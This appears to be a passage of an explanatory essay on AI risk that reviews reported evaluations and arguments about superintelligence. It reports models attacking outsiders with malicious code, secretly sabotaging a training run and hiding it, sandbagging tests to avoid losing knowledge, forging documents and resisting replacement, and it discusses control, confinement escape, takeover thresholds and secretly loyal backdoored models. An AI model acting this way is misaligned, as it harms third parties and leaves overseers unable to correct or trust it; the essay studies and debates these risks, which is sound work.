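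Anthropic found no sign that any of the models wanted anything beyond the assigned task, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic is judging its own product, but it has also arranged for METR to investigate independently. It admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning. Based on those tests, it had rated Mythos 5's conduct as roughly comparable to that of its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8.

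### Does misconduct increase with capability?

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated exercises in which they could attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and the reasoning that usually preceded a decision not to.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
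| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, which suggests that *a* was low. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack to be wrong, which suggests that *p* was low, at least in this test. If attacking became easier, GPT-5.5's rate might rise much more than Opus 5.5's. These explanations rely on the models' written reasoning, which may be incomplete, so they are only a rough guide.

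Among OpenAI's models, the rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as capability increased. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in later models. If the fall is genuine, developers can make a capable model much better behaved within months. But the later Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the fall.

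Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. When it added more exercises in good conduct, the model reasoned with less bias on a test it hadn't trained on. However, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still acted harmfully roughly 30% of the time in Anthropic's reconstruction of its incidents, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. In UK AISI's tests, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The tests counted somewhat different actions, but a gap this large shows that a model's rate of misconduct varies with the situation.

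Another reason GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret is that in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may therefore have behaved worse than it would have in a real exercise, although the attacks were still outside its instructions.

Apollo Research's older results, which cover models up to Claude Opus 4, show a similarly uneven pattern. More capable models schemed more on average, but some schemed significantly less than weaker models on particular tasks. When testers didn't push the models strongly towards a goal, the released version of Opus 4 schemed about half as often as an earlier version, though still more often than Anthropic's Sonnet models. When they did, the two versions didn't differ significantly. The early version also forged legal documents and tried to make its preferred policy outlast its own replacement.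 These attempts probably wouldn't have worked, so ability limited what the model achieved more than inclination did.

A model's developer and training may matter as much as its general capability. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in charge of a training run at a fictional AI company. The training was meant to remove a model's capacity for introspection, and in the scenario the assistant had already objected and lost the argument. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once, and the other ten models never did in 200 trials.

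Many of those ten still overruled the team but reported it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in only two. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they searched for a scenario that would produce failures and adjusted it using only a few of them. A model that never misbehaved in its 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of about 16%.

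### Consistent and random errors

The same model can also act very differently in the same situation. Lynch and colleagues describe a founder who asks an AI assistant to send investors a misleading notice about how much money the company has left. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice and helped to hide a payment to the founder. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice but later warned the investors not to rely on it, although the founder had told it to stop acting.

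Such differences make it hard to attribute a goal to the model. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into a consistent part and a random part. If a model attempts a task many times, then

average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The first term is high if the model keeps missing in the same direction, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal. The variance is high if its results are scattered. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. The invented models in this table are equally inaccurate but differ greatly in incoherence.

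| Errors on two attempts | Consistent part | Random part | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 and +10 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| +14 and −2 | 36 | 64 | 64% |
| +10 and −10 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Model size had mixed effects, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. They therefore expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

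This is a serious challenge to the claim about outcome, which depends on a superintelligence consistently pursuing a goal. But incoherence is the random share of the error, so it can rise even when both random and consistent errors fall. If the consistent part falls from 50 to 5 and the random part from 50 to 25, incoherence rises from 50% to 83%, although the total error has fallen by more than two-thirds. Long tasks don't always produce scattered behaviour either. Mythos 5, for example, continued its attack in all 25 runs. And a system that couldn't act coherently over a long project would be of little use in AI research, so developers have a strong incentive to remove random errors, though they may find consistent ones harder to notice.

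### A goal, a misunderstanding, a role or a habit?

A model can misbehave consistently for reasons other than a goal of its own, such as ambiguous instructions. In a well-known sandbagging test, a model reads that if it scores well on arithmetic questions, the developers will remove its knowledge of arithmetic instead of deploying the model. Some models then do badly on purpose, which looks like self-preservation.

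One group of researchers thought two of these models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, might have misread the situation as a request for a low score. They changed the materials to make the user's wishes clearer, without telling the models to do their best. In one version, they added a note saying that the model should never have been able to see the information about consequences. The sandbagging stopped, and they concluded that ambiguity fully explained it.

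A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier study of o3, disagreed. In that study, o3 did badly when a high score would mean losing knowledge or deployment, but not when a high score had other consequences. A model that had merely misunderstood the request should have done badly in both cases. The new study's author replied that the prompt had mentioned deployment, so only the consequences involving deployment conflicted with it. The critic then presented results from prompts without that wording, and o3 still did badly on several of them.

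The author accepted that this answered the objection and regretted using the phrase "fully explained" about o3, but remained confident about R1. The author and the critic still disagreed about what it means when a small change removes the behaviour. The author had developed the changes on R1 and applied them to o3 without further adjustment, which makes it less likely that they worked by luck. The critic thought some harmless-looking change could make almost any misconduct disappear, so misconduct would always be easy to excuse as confusion. The critic claimed only that at least some of o3's behaviour depended on what would happen to the model. The evidence seems to support that, but it doesn't show a strong or general wish to survive.

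Misunderstanding explains Opus 4.7's mistake about permission better than it explains Mythos 5's attack. Mythos 5 continued after the researchers had clarified the facts, and even when it correctly described the harm in its own answers.

Some models may instead be playing a part that the scenario suggests. In the sabotage scenario that Lynch and colleagues ran, the instructions described Gemini as the project's unofficial technical lead, and the message history showed it losing an argument, as might happen at the start of a story about a rebellious machine. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspecting a test made little difference, although the numbers are small. Misconduct could still do harm if a model were playing a part, because it can affect real people,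 such as the maintainer in the July incident involving Mythos 5.

Something like habit may also lead a model to carry on with whatever is already under way, as some models did when UK AISI had them continue an attempt at sabotage. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence hadn't changed.

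More than one of these explanations can be true, and most of them still concern motivation in the broad sense. Readiness to finish a task even when that harms a stranger and readiness to continue misconduct already begun are both stable tendencies. None of the tests shows a model carrying an ambition of its own from one task to the next.

### When a tendency counts against release

A model's bad tendencies can count against releasing it even when it can't do much harm. After testing the early version of Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy it. The testers judged that the model wasn't capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming, but objected to how often it schemed and deceived. They remain unsure whether the advice was too cautious. One difficulty was that they didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards it would have.

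Whether a model's bad tendency should prevent its release depends partly on whether safeguards would block the harm it attempts. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in tests before its public release, the model took unauthorised action more often than previous OpenAI models. UK AISI had switched off the safeguards designed to block such action, so the results show what the model attempts without them.

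Apollo Research's advice also covered use inside the company. Internal use matters more for an intelligence explosion than public release does, because a model can contribute to AI research without being released.

### From current models to a superintelligence

Tests of current models can refute some general claims about more capable ones. Mythos 5 kept attacking after it could explain the harm, so understanding that an act would harm someone isn't enough to prevent it. A superintelligence might behave differently, but its better understanding alone isn't a reason to expect that. The tests also show that tendencies can change a great deal between model versions of similar ability, so more capability doesn't have to bring more misconduct.

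Tests of current AI models can't provide a rate for a superintelligence, because all the models tested so far would fall near the "weak" row in the earlier table of invented risks.

Evaluators can give a model the chance to undermine a research project, but they also can't give it a real chance to take permanent control, which is the opportunity that matters most. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

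Even if a test accurately measures a low rate of harmful behavior, that rate might not be low enough. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 similar runs is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. People can usually stop an attack by a current model and retrain it, but a single successful attack by a superintelligence might leave nobody able to do either.

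As models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence. Bad behaviour is still useful evidence even when a model states that its surroundings are fake, because it might wrongly believe the same about real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models expressed this belief in 0.76% of the company's internal use. If a superintelligence recognised every test, its results would show only how it behaves when it knows people are watching. Evaluators would then need evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour, such as measurements of its internal activity. Anthropic tried such measurements on Mythos 5 and found only weak evidence that the model's statements might not match its internal state.

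## Can the outcome be good even if the machines' motives are not?

Tests of current models can't establish what a superintelligence would do once nobody could stop it, so people would be safer if its motives didn't matter. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides the fear of an AI takeover into two claims, that superintelligent systems might become able to disempower humanity permanently and that they might then be motivated to do it. A takeover requires both the ability and the motive, so people could prevent it by giving the machines good motives or by leaving machines with bad motives no workable way to take over.

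In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith explains that a machine goes rogue when it prefers its best way of seizing power to its best way of cooperating, which depends on both its motives and its options. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 30. It then has reason to attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 30%. The table shows how people could raise that threshold.

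| What people change | Chance of success above which a takeover is worth trying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| They make cooperation worth 60 to the machine | 60% |
| They give it an aversion to violence that takes 50 off the value of any attempt | 80% |
| They give it an aversion that takes 75 off | It never tries |

Blocking a machine's options lowers its chance of taking over the world but doesn't change how high that chance must be before it tries. This is enough to deter a weak machine with a 10% chance of success. But if a machine is certain to succeed, people have to give it a strong aversion to taking over or make cooperation worth as much to it as ruling the world.

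### Why options get harder to control

Carlsmith expects control over options to weaken as machines improve, mainly because a more capable machine can find strategies that people wouldn't think of and might not recognise in progress. Even a defender as capable as the attacker can lose. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one of whom has to protect a painting in a museum from the other. The defender could think of any one method the thief might use, but there are too many to block, and most look innocent until it is too late.

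Developers could instead limit what the machine can do, for example by removing its knowledge of hacking. But they can't take this very far and still have a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks that closing a superintelligence's routes to power would take superhuman help. An AI helper that people couldn't trust might side with the machine it was supposed to contain. Developers would therefore need helpers with reliable motives, perhaps a large number of weaker and narrower systems working together.

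He is therefore most optimistic about controlling the options of roughly human-level systems, which might be too weak to take over but able to do a lot of safety research. He thinks people will probably also need a mature science of motivation by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. Until then, he recommends working on both approaches so that one can fail without disaster.

Rewards for cooperation have a similar limit. People can offer a machine computing power or freedom without knowing what it ultimately wants, because both are useful for almost any goal. But the machine has to believe the offer, and a model that has been through many tests built on false information may doubt a genuine one. Carlsmith advises against threats, partly because a world in which powerful agents threaten each other could go extremely badly for everyone. The greatest difficulty is that a machine able to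 take over could take whatever people offered it, and more.

How much people would have to give a machine to keep it from attempting a takeover depends on what the machine is like. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and an attempted takeover would leave the machine with all of them or none. The table shows how many units the machine would need to be as well off without making the attempt.

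| What the machine wants | 50% chance of success | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, with every unit worth the same | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| As much as possible, with value equal to the square root of the amount | 25 | 81 | 98 |
| 10 units and no more | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |

People could keep the machine in the bottom row content with a tenth of everything, even if it was certain to win, but once the machine in the top row was strong, keeping it content would take more than anyone could offer. Carlsmith likewise expects rewards to work best on wants that a modest amount can satisfy. So motivation still matters when people reward machines for cooperating, but the machines' motives need only be modest rather than good, which developers may find easier to achieve.

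### Can people keep a superintelligence confined?

Chalmers divides precautions into internal constraints, which shape the machine's abilities and values, and external constraints, which shape its relations with people. His main external constraint is to create advanced AI inside a simulated world, where it can't act on ours or compete with us for space and energy. He calls the ideal version a "leakproof singularity".

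*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of his talk on the subject, records that he thought simulated evolution was the most likely route to advanced AI. He also argued that a sealed virtual world was the safest place for it. The seal would matter a great deal if AI were evolved, because he worried about the values of evolved systems.

His 2010 article argues that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless:

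1. A machine that has no effect on people is of no use to them. They must at least observe it, and then some information gets out.
2. The people observing it can presumably release it, for instance by connecting it to the internet.
3. If it can talk to them, it can give them reasons to. It might offer to cure diseases and save people who would otherwise die within days. A superintelligence that understood human psychology would know which reasons would work.
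4. If it can't talk to them but has read human texts, it can still predict how observers will react and behave in whatever way gets it released.
5. People must therefore keep information about themselves from getting in. But they designed the machine's world, and it may learn about them from quirks in the design.

The dilemma is not absolute, because usefulness comes in degrees. Suppose only mathematical proofs can leave the simulated world, and a simple program discards any that contain an error. People would learn a lot from such a machine, and it would have little room to persuade them of anything else. But no simple program can check a plan for running a company or ending a war, so the machine could not be used for most of the work that people want a superintelligence to do.

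Chalmers thinks a superintelligence that wanted to escape confinement almost certainly would. He is more hopeful about human-level systems and their first successors, which people could probably observe for a while without giving them control over our world. Confinement might also slow an explosion. The machines could run no faster than their host computer, and designers could run their minds separately from the simulated physics, as video games do with their characters, so that a machine examining its own simulated body would find no brain to improve.

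Developers have given up most of these protections. Before anyone uses a language model, its developers have already broken the rule against letting information in by training it on enormous amounts of human writing. Companies also routinely connect these models to the internet.

### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson cared more that machines obey the law than that they share our values. In a 2009 blog post quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compared living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly care that the locals obey the law and respect property. If the robots kept the peace with us using the same law they used among themselves, our savings might buy us a comfortable, though not central, place in an extremely rich world.

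Chalmers answers in a footnote that a machine with much more power than us and sufficiently different values would have little incentive to obey our laws. Its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

Hanson's best protection against this is the condition that one law covers everybody. If robots confiscated people's savings, they would weaken a rule that also protected their own property from other robots. But they might easily apply that rule to robots and not to people. European settlers enforced property law strictly among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived on it. Ants are also an imperfect comparison, because they have never owned anything under our law or made a contract with us, whereas people would start out owning nearly everything.

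Hanson meant his argument to apply even when robots are vastly more capable than people, and people couldn't enforce the law on such robots themselves. The robots would have to obey it either because they were disposed to, which is a matter of motivation, or because other robots made them. If they obeyed by disposition, Hanson's proposal would change which motive developers should aim for, but developers would still need to aim for one.

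### Could legal rights for AI make peace pay?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a way to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace whatever their goals. They start with current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. Suppose a system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%. The owner would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law allows this. The system therefore has reason to resist, and because governments would support the owner, it also has reason to disempower people in general.

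The table gives the result for either side, humans or AI systems. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration.

| | The other side attacks | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like some versions of Conitzer's race between developers. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to delete it.

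Salib and Goldstein show that giving an AI a right not to be deleted would prevent conflict only in some versions of their game. People would still make the AI work for them, but the law would leave it something of value. The AI will obey instead of attacking only if its share is above 1,000, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, giving the AI 1,500 and people 3,500 meets both conditions. But if a one-sided attack brings in only 3,999, no division works, because giving the AI even 1,000 leaves people with 2,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that cost them money.

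Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court would stop its owner from taking the computing time back. A contract not to attack would be useless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Small trades don't have this problem, and both sides gain from each one. If every trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

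Attacking is still the best response to an attack, however, so each side needs some confidence that the other will trade. If lasting peace is worth *T* to each side and *p* is the chance that the other side trades, trading is better when

*p* × *T* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 1,000 ÷ (*T* − 4,000).

| Number of trades if peace lasts | Value to each side | Confidence needed |
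|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

At 1,667 trades, a small doubt about the other side is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to become far larger than that. They think the law would also help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, the total can't exceed 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), which is above 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. A machine that discounted by 0.1% per trade would value endless peace at no more than 3,000 and would prefer a surprise attack.

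An intelligence explosion could create a risk that the AI will stop needing people and trade will end. This risk has the same effect as impatience. If the chance of this is 0.1% at each trade, the AI can again expect only about 3,000 from peace.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Both results involve human groups, and neither group was likely to become thousands of times more capable than the other within a few years.

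### When people have little left to sell

Trade protects people only while the machines want something from them. Salib and Goldstein argue that this protection could last long after machines are better than people at every job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, a machine that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers, so that it could use every chip for finding primes.

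Whether this works depends on which resource the machine is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so a machine short of chips can gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, so if the machine is short of energy and does every job more efficiently than they can, keeping them alive wastes a scarce resource. Salib and Goldstein accept that the machine would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable machine would end the energy shortage, for example by developing fusion power. But a machine short of chips might also build more of them, and then lack the energy to run them.

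Peace could also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with an even chance of victory for each side. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI's chance of winning is instead 99%, it can expect 79.2% from war, so peace can leave people with at most 20.8%. If the AI could also win while destroying only 1% of resources, people could get at most about 2%. In a rich enough world, that might still support the comfortable retirement that Hanson described.

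Salib and Goldstein claim the benefit of rights only for systems of moderate power, meaning roughly human-level ability with a wide margin on both sides. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights. Rights make no difference against a system that could reliably overpower humanity with few losses. They add that some superintelligent systems might still count as moderate, if those systems would lose a lot in a war or wanted something people had.

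Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI system become overpowering, by letting it earn money to buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems no right to improve themselves, and might forbid them to do so without human oversight. Otherwise people might expect the systems they trade with to outgrow them, and attack while they still could. The systems could foresee this and attack first. Peace through trade therefore depends on somebody preventing an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and can't be relied on to make one safe.

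Salib and Goldstein's approach also needs machines with particular motives. The machines must be patient, and consistent enough to follow their interests over thousands of trades, though they don't have to care about people. If the failures of advanced AI turn out to be as erratic as Hägele and colleagues expect, incentives may not prevent them. Salib and Goldstein contrast their approach with a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others to train AI systems to want to obey the law. The two approaches could work together, since a machine that wanted to obey the law would need less incentive to do so.

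### Could a powerful machine have no goals at all?

One way to avoid bad goals would be to build a machine with no goals of its own. Chalmers considered AI that only answers questions or carries out specified tasks. He thought it might pose fewer risks in the hands of a responsible controller, and might be a useful first step. But he expected the arrangement to be unstable, because somebody would eventually create a more independent machine, if only by simulating a human brain.

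In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more detailed design, called Scientist AI. Unlike Drexler's collection of narrow services, it would have a broad understanding of the world. One part would produce theories that might explain the evidence and estimate how probable each theory is. Another part would answer questions by combining their predictions. For example, it might give three theories about a disease probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If those theories put a drug's chance of working at 90%, 50% and 10%, the system would answer

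0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 70%

The system would be trained to give accurate probabilities, without regard to what people did with them, so it would have no stake in whether anybody took the drug. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

Bengio and colleagues do not limit their system to human-level ability. They hope that more computing power would make its answers more accurate without giving it goals of its own, and that the system could help people find out whether superintelligent agents can be safe. Whether training can produce such a system is uncertain. Goal misgeneralization might lead a predictor to prefer self-fulfilling answers. If it forecast that a bank would fail and customers believed it, the forecast could cause the failure. To prevent this, the designers would have to make it predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

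Even if they succeeded, users could easily turn the system into an agent. A short program could ask it which of a thousand actions would be most likely to earn a company the most money, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Together, the program and the predictor would pursue a goal, although neither wants anything. The goal would be whatever the user typed, and anything the user left out would pose the same danger. Someone could use the same method to build better AI by asking which change to the system's code would most improve it.

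Customers' preference for agents gives companies a strong reason to do this. The program could also use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to harm people, and reject the dangerous ones. But the predictor has no goals, so this check would happen only if people chose to include it. A company that left it out might finish its work faster than a more careful competitor.

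## Can the outcome be bad even if the machines' motives are good?

A machine with no goals of its own leaves the choice of goal to whoever uses it, and good motives may not remove that danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to take over. This is partly why they reject the "all or nothing" view, which they attribute to many people who expect superintelligence. On that view, either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and AI solves all our other problems.

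### Obedience or good values

"Good motives" can mean that a machine obeys whoever is in charge of it, or that it acts on good values of its own. The two lead to the same behaviour for most everyday requests, but the table shows some orders for which the behaviour differs.

| Order | A machine that obeys | A machine that acts on its own good values |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest the opposition | Does it | Refuses |
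| Carry out a lawful policy that it expects to cost lives | Does it | May refuse, or look for a way round the policy |
| Accept retraining that will change its values | Does it | May resist if it expects the new values to be worse |

An obedient machine is only as good as the person giving the orders. A machine with its own values is less likely to carry out bad orders, but people may be unable to correct it if its values are slightly wrong or if people disagree with it. A developer could combine the two by training a machine to obey all lawful orders and no others, but the result would then depend on who makes the law.

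### How obedience could help a small group seize power

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a small group whose machines did the work would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

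Suppose a plot needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If machines replace all but 20 people, that chance rises to 12%, and if they replace all but five, it rises to 59%. In a real coup, many people wait to see who is winning, so their choices aren't independent, and the need for many participants protects society less than this calculation suggests. But each person the plotters replace is still one fewer who might refuse or warn somebody.

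In *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of work it published, the research organisation Forethought names three ways AI would make coups easier. An AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. And a few people could gain exclusive access to systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and even established democracies are at risk.

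A secret loyalty would be a particular problem in an intelligence explosion. Somebody could train a model to serve the company in ordinary situations but to serve someone else after a certain signal. Testers who didn't know the signal would probably see only good behaviour. The model might then pass the loyalty on to its successors, much as a teacher model passed on to its students a habit of answering some requests in French.

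Plotters with exclusive access to a machine far more capable than anyone else's may not need it to be unusually loyal. The danger then comes from the gap in capability between them and everyone else. Making machines more obedient doesn't narrow that gap, and it makes the most capable machine more useful to whoever holds it.

Davidson and colleagues propose measures that would give other people back the ability to refuse to help plotters. They want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several other parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If five companies each supplied a fifth of an army's systems, a secret loyalty in one company's model would give the plotters control of only a fifth of them.

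Sharing access also creates risks, however. In Conitzer's game, one confident developer is enough to start a dangerous race, and wider access means more parties could be that developer. It also gives more people the chance to misuse any information about weapons that the systems can provide. A policy that protects against a coup could therefore make other disasters more likely, so how widely to share access depends on which danger is greater.

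Someone who thinks motivation is the key factor could reply that a machine willing to help with a coup doesn't have good motives. That seems reasonable, but it means obedience isn't enough and machines need some values of their own.

### When economies, states and cultures stop needing people

Even a world in which every machine refuses to join a coup could slowly stop serving people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

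1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can work without human labour and thought.
2. AI will increasingly do this work better and more cheaply, and organisations that keep using people will lose to those that don't.
3. As the systems come to need people less, people will have less influence over them, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
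4. The failures will reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence governments and public opinion.
5. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The economy is the clearest case. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the buyers have money to spend because others want their work. If AI does the work, the money no longer goes mainly to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

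Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers for an economy that grows tenfold.

| | Size of the economy | Share paid for human work | Income from human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 60% | 60 |
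| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Absolute disempowerment | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

In the middle row, people earn more than they do now, so they may not notice that anything is wrong. But machines could also use land and energy, and their demand might push up prices. If land became ten times as expensive, an income of 100 would buy as much land as 10 does now. People might then have plenty of entertainment but be unable to afford a home.

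States also depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and willingly obey the law. Even autocrats need the public to tolerate them. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, and that this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

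Cultures have so far depended on people to carry them. A harmful ideology can spread, but if it ruins the communities that believe in it, it tends to disappear with them. This limit would weaken if machines could keep ideas alive by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Developers trained later models on text that included what people had written about Sydney online, and models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney has done little harm, but it shows how a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

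None of this requires any machine to want power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". This conclusion applies most directly to machines that do what their designers want. It would take a further argument to show that it also applies to machines with good values of their own.

Suppose 100 companies each have an AI manager that must decide whether to replace the company's workers. Replacing them saves the company 10, but the lost wages reduce sales by 15, spread evenly across all 100 companies. Each company therefore gains 9.85 by replacing its workers, whatever the others do. If they all do it, each saves 10, loses 15 and ends up 5 worse off, and the workers lose their pay as well. An obedient manager replaces the workers. A manager with good values might refuse, because refusing saves others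 more than it costs the company, but the company can install a different manager.

The AI managers would have more influence if they all had the same values and acted together. They could refuse to replace workers anywhere until governments found another way to support them. But AI systems would then be deciding economic policy, perhaps against the wishes of governments and owners. So good values can stop gradual disempowerment if the machines are powerful enough to overrule people, but in that case people have already lost much of their control.

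### Would people really lose their influence?

One reply is that people could stay influential without jobs by owning shares in AI companies, receiving payments from the state and voting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might share in the growth this way. But property and benefits depend on states that protect them, and states that no longer need their citizens have less reason to do so. The reply therefore works only if these protections outlast the states' dependence on their citizens, which helped to produce them. This is possible, since many states support citizens who will never work again, though at present those citizens have working relatives and belong to a public that the state still needs.

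The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports another reply, from a Harvard lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said that people who expect machines to take over society have overestimated the speed of the change. If they had heard today's AI systems described five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. Ball conceded that he could be wrong, especially if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

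People who expect disempowerment can also expect a good period first, so present employment doesn't prove them wrong. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while machines still need people for some tasks, then collapse shortly before the machines can do everything. This fits the bottleneck arithmetic, since the last tasks that need people can be very valuable. In that case, high wages would show that machines can't yet do every task, but we couldn't use them to predict what will happen when machines can.

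*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a fair point, since AI depends on chip factories, power stations and political stability. If millions of people lost their incomes to AI, the unrest might stop its progress. An interruption wouldn't necessarily leave people better off, but it might give them time to change course.

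Finally, people might notice the problem and act together to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult because people who want to protect human influence would have to work through governments and public debate, which AI would be changing at the same time. This seems more convincing if the transition is fast. They describe a plausible way for people to lose influence even if no machine has bad motives, but we can't tell from their argument how likely it is. Their claim that people would die out is weaker, because it also requires nearly every source of support to fail.

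### Problems that arrive too early

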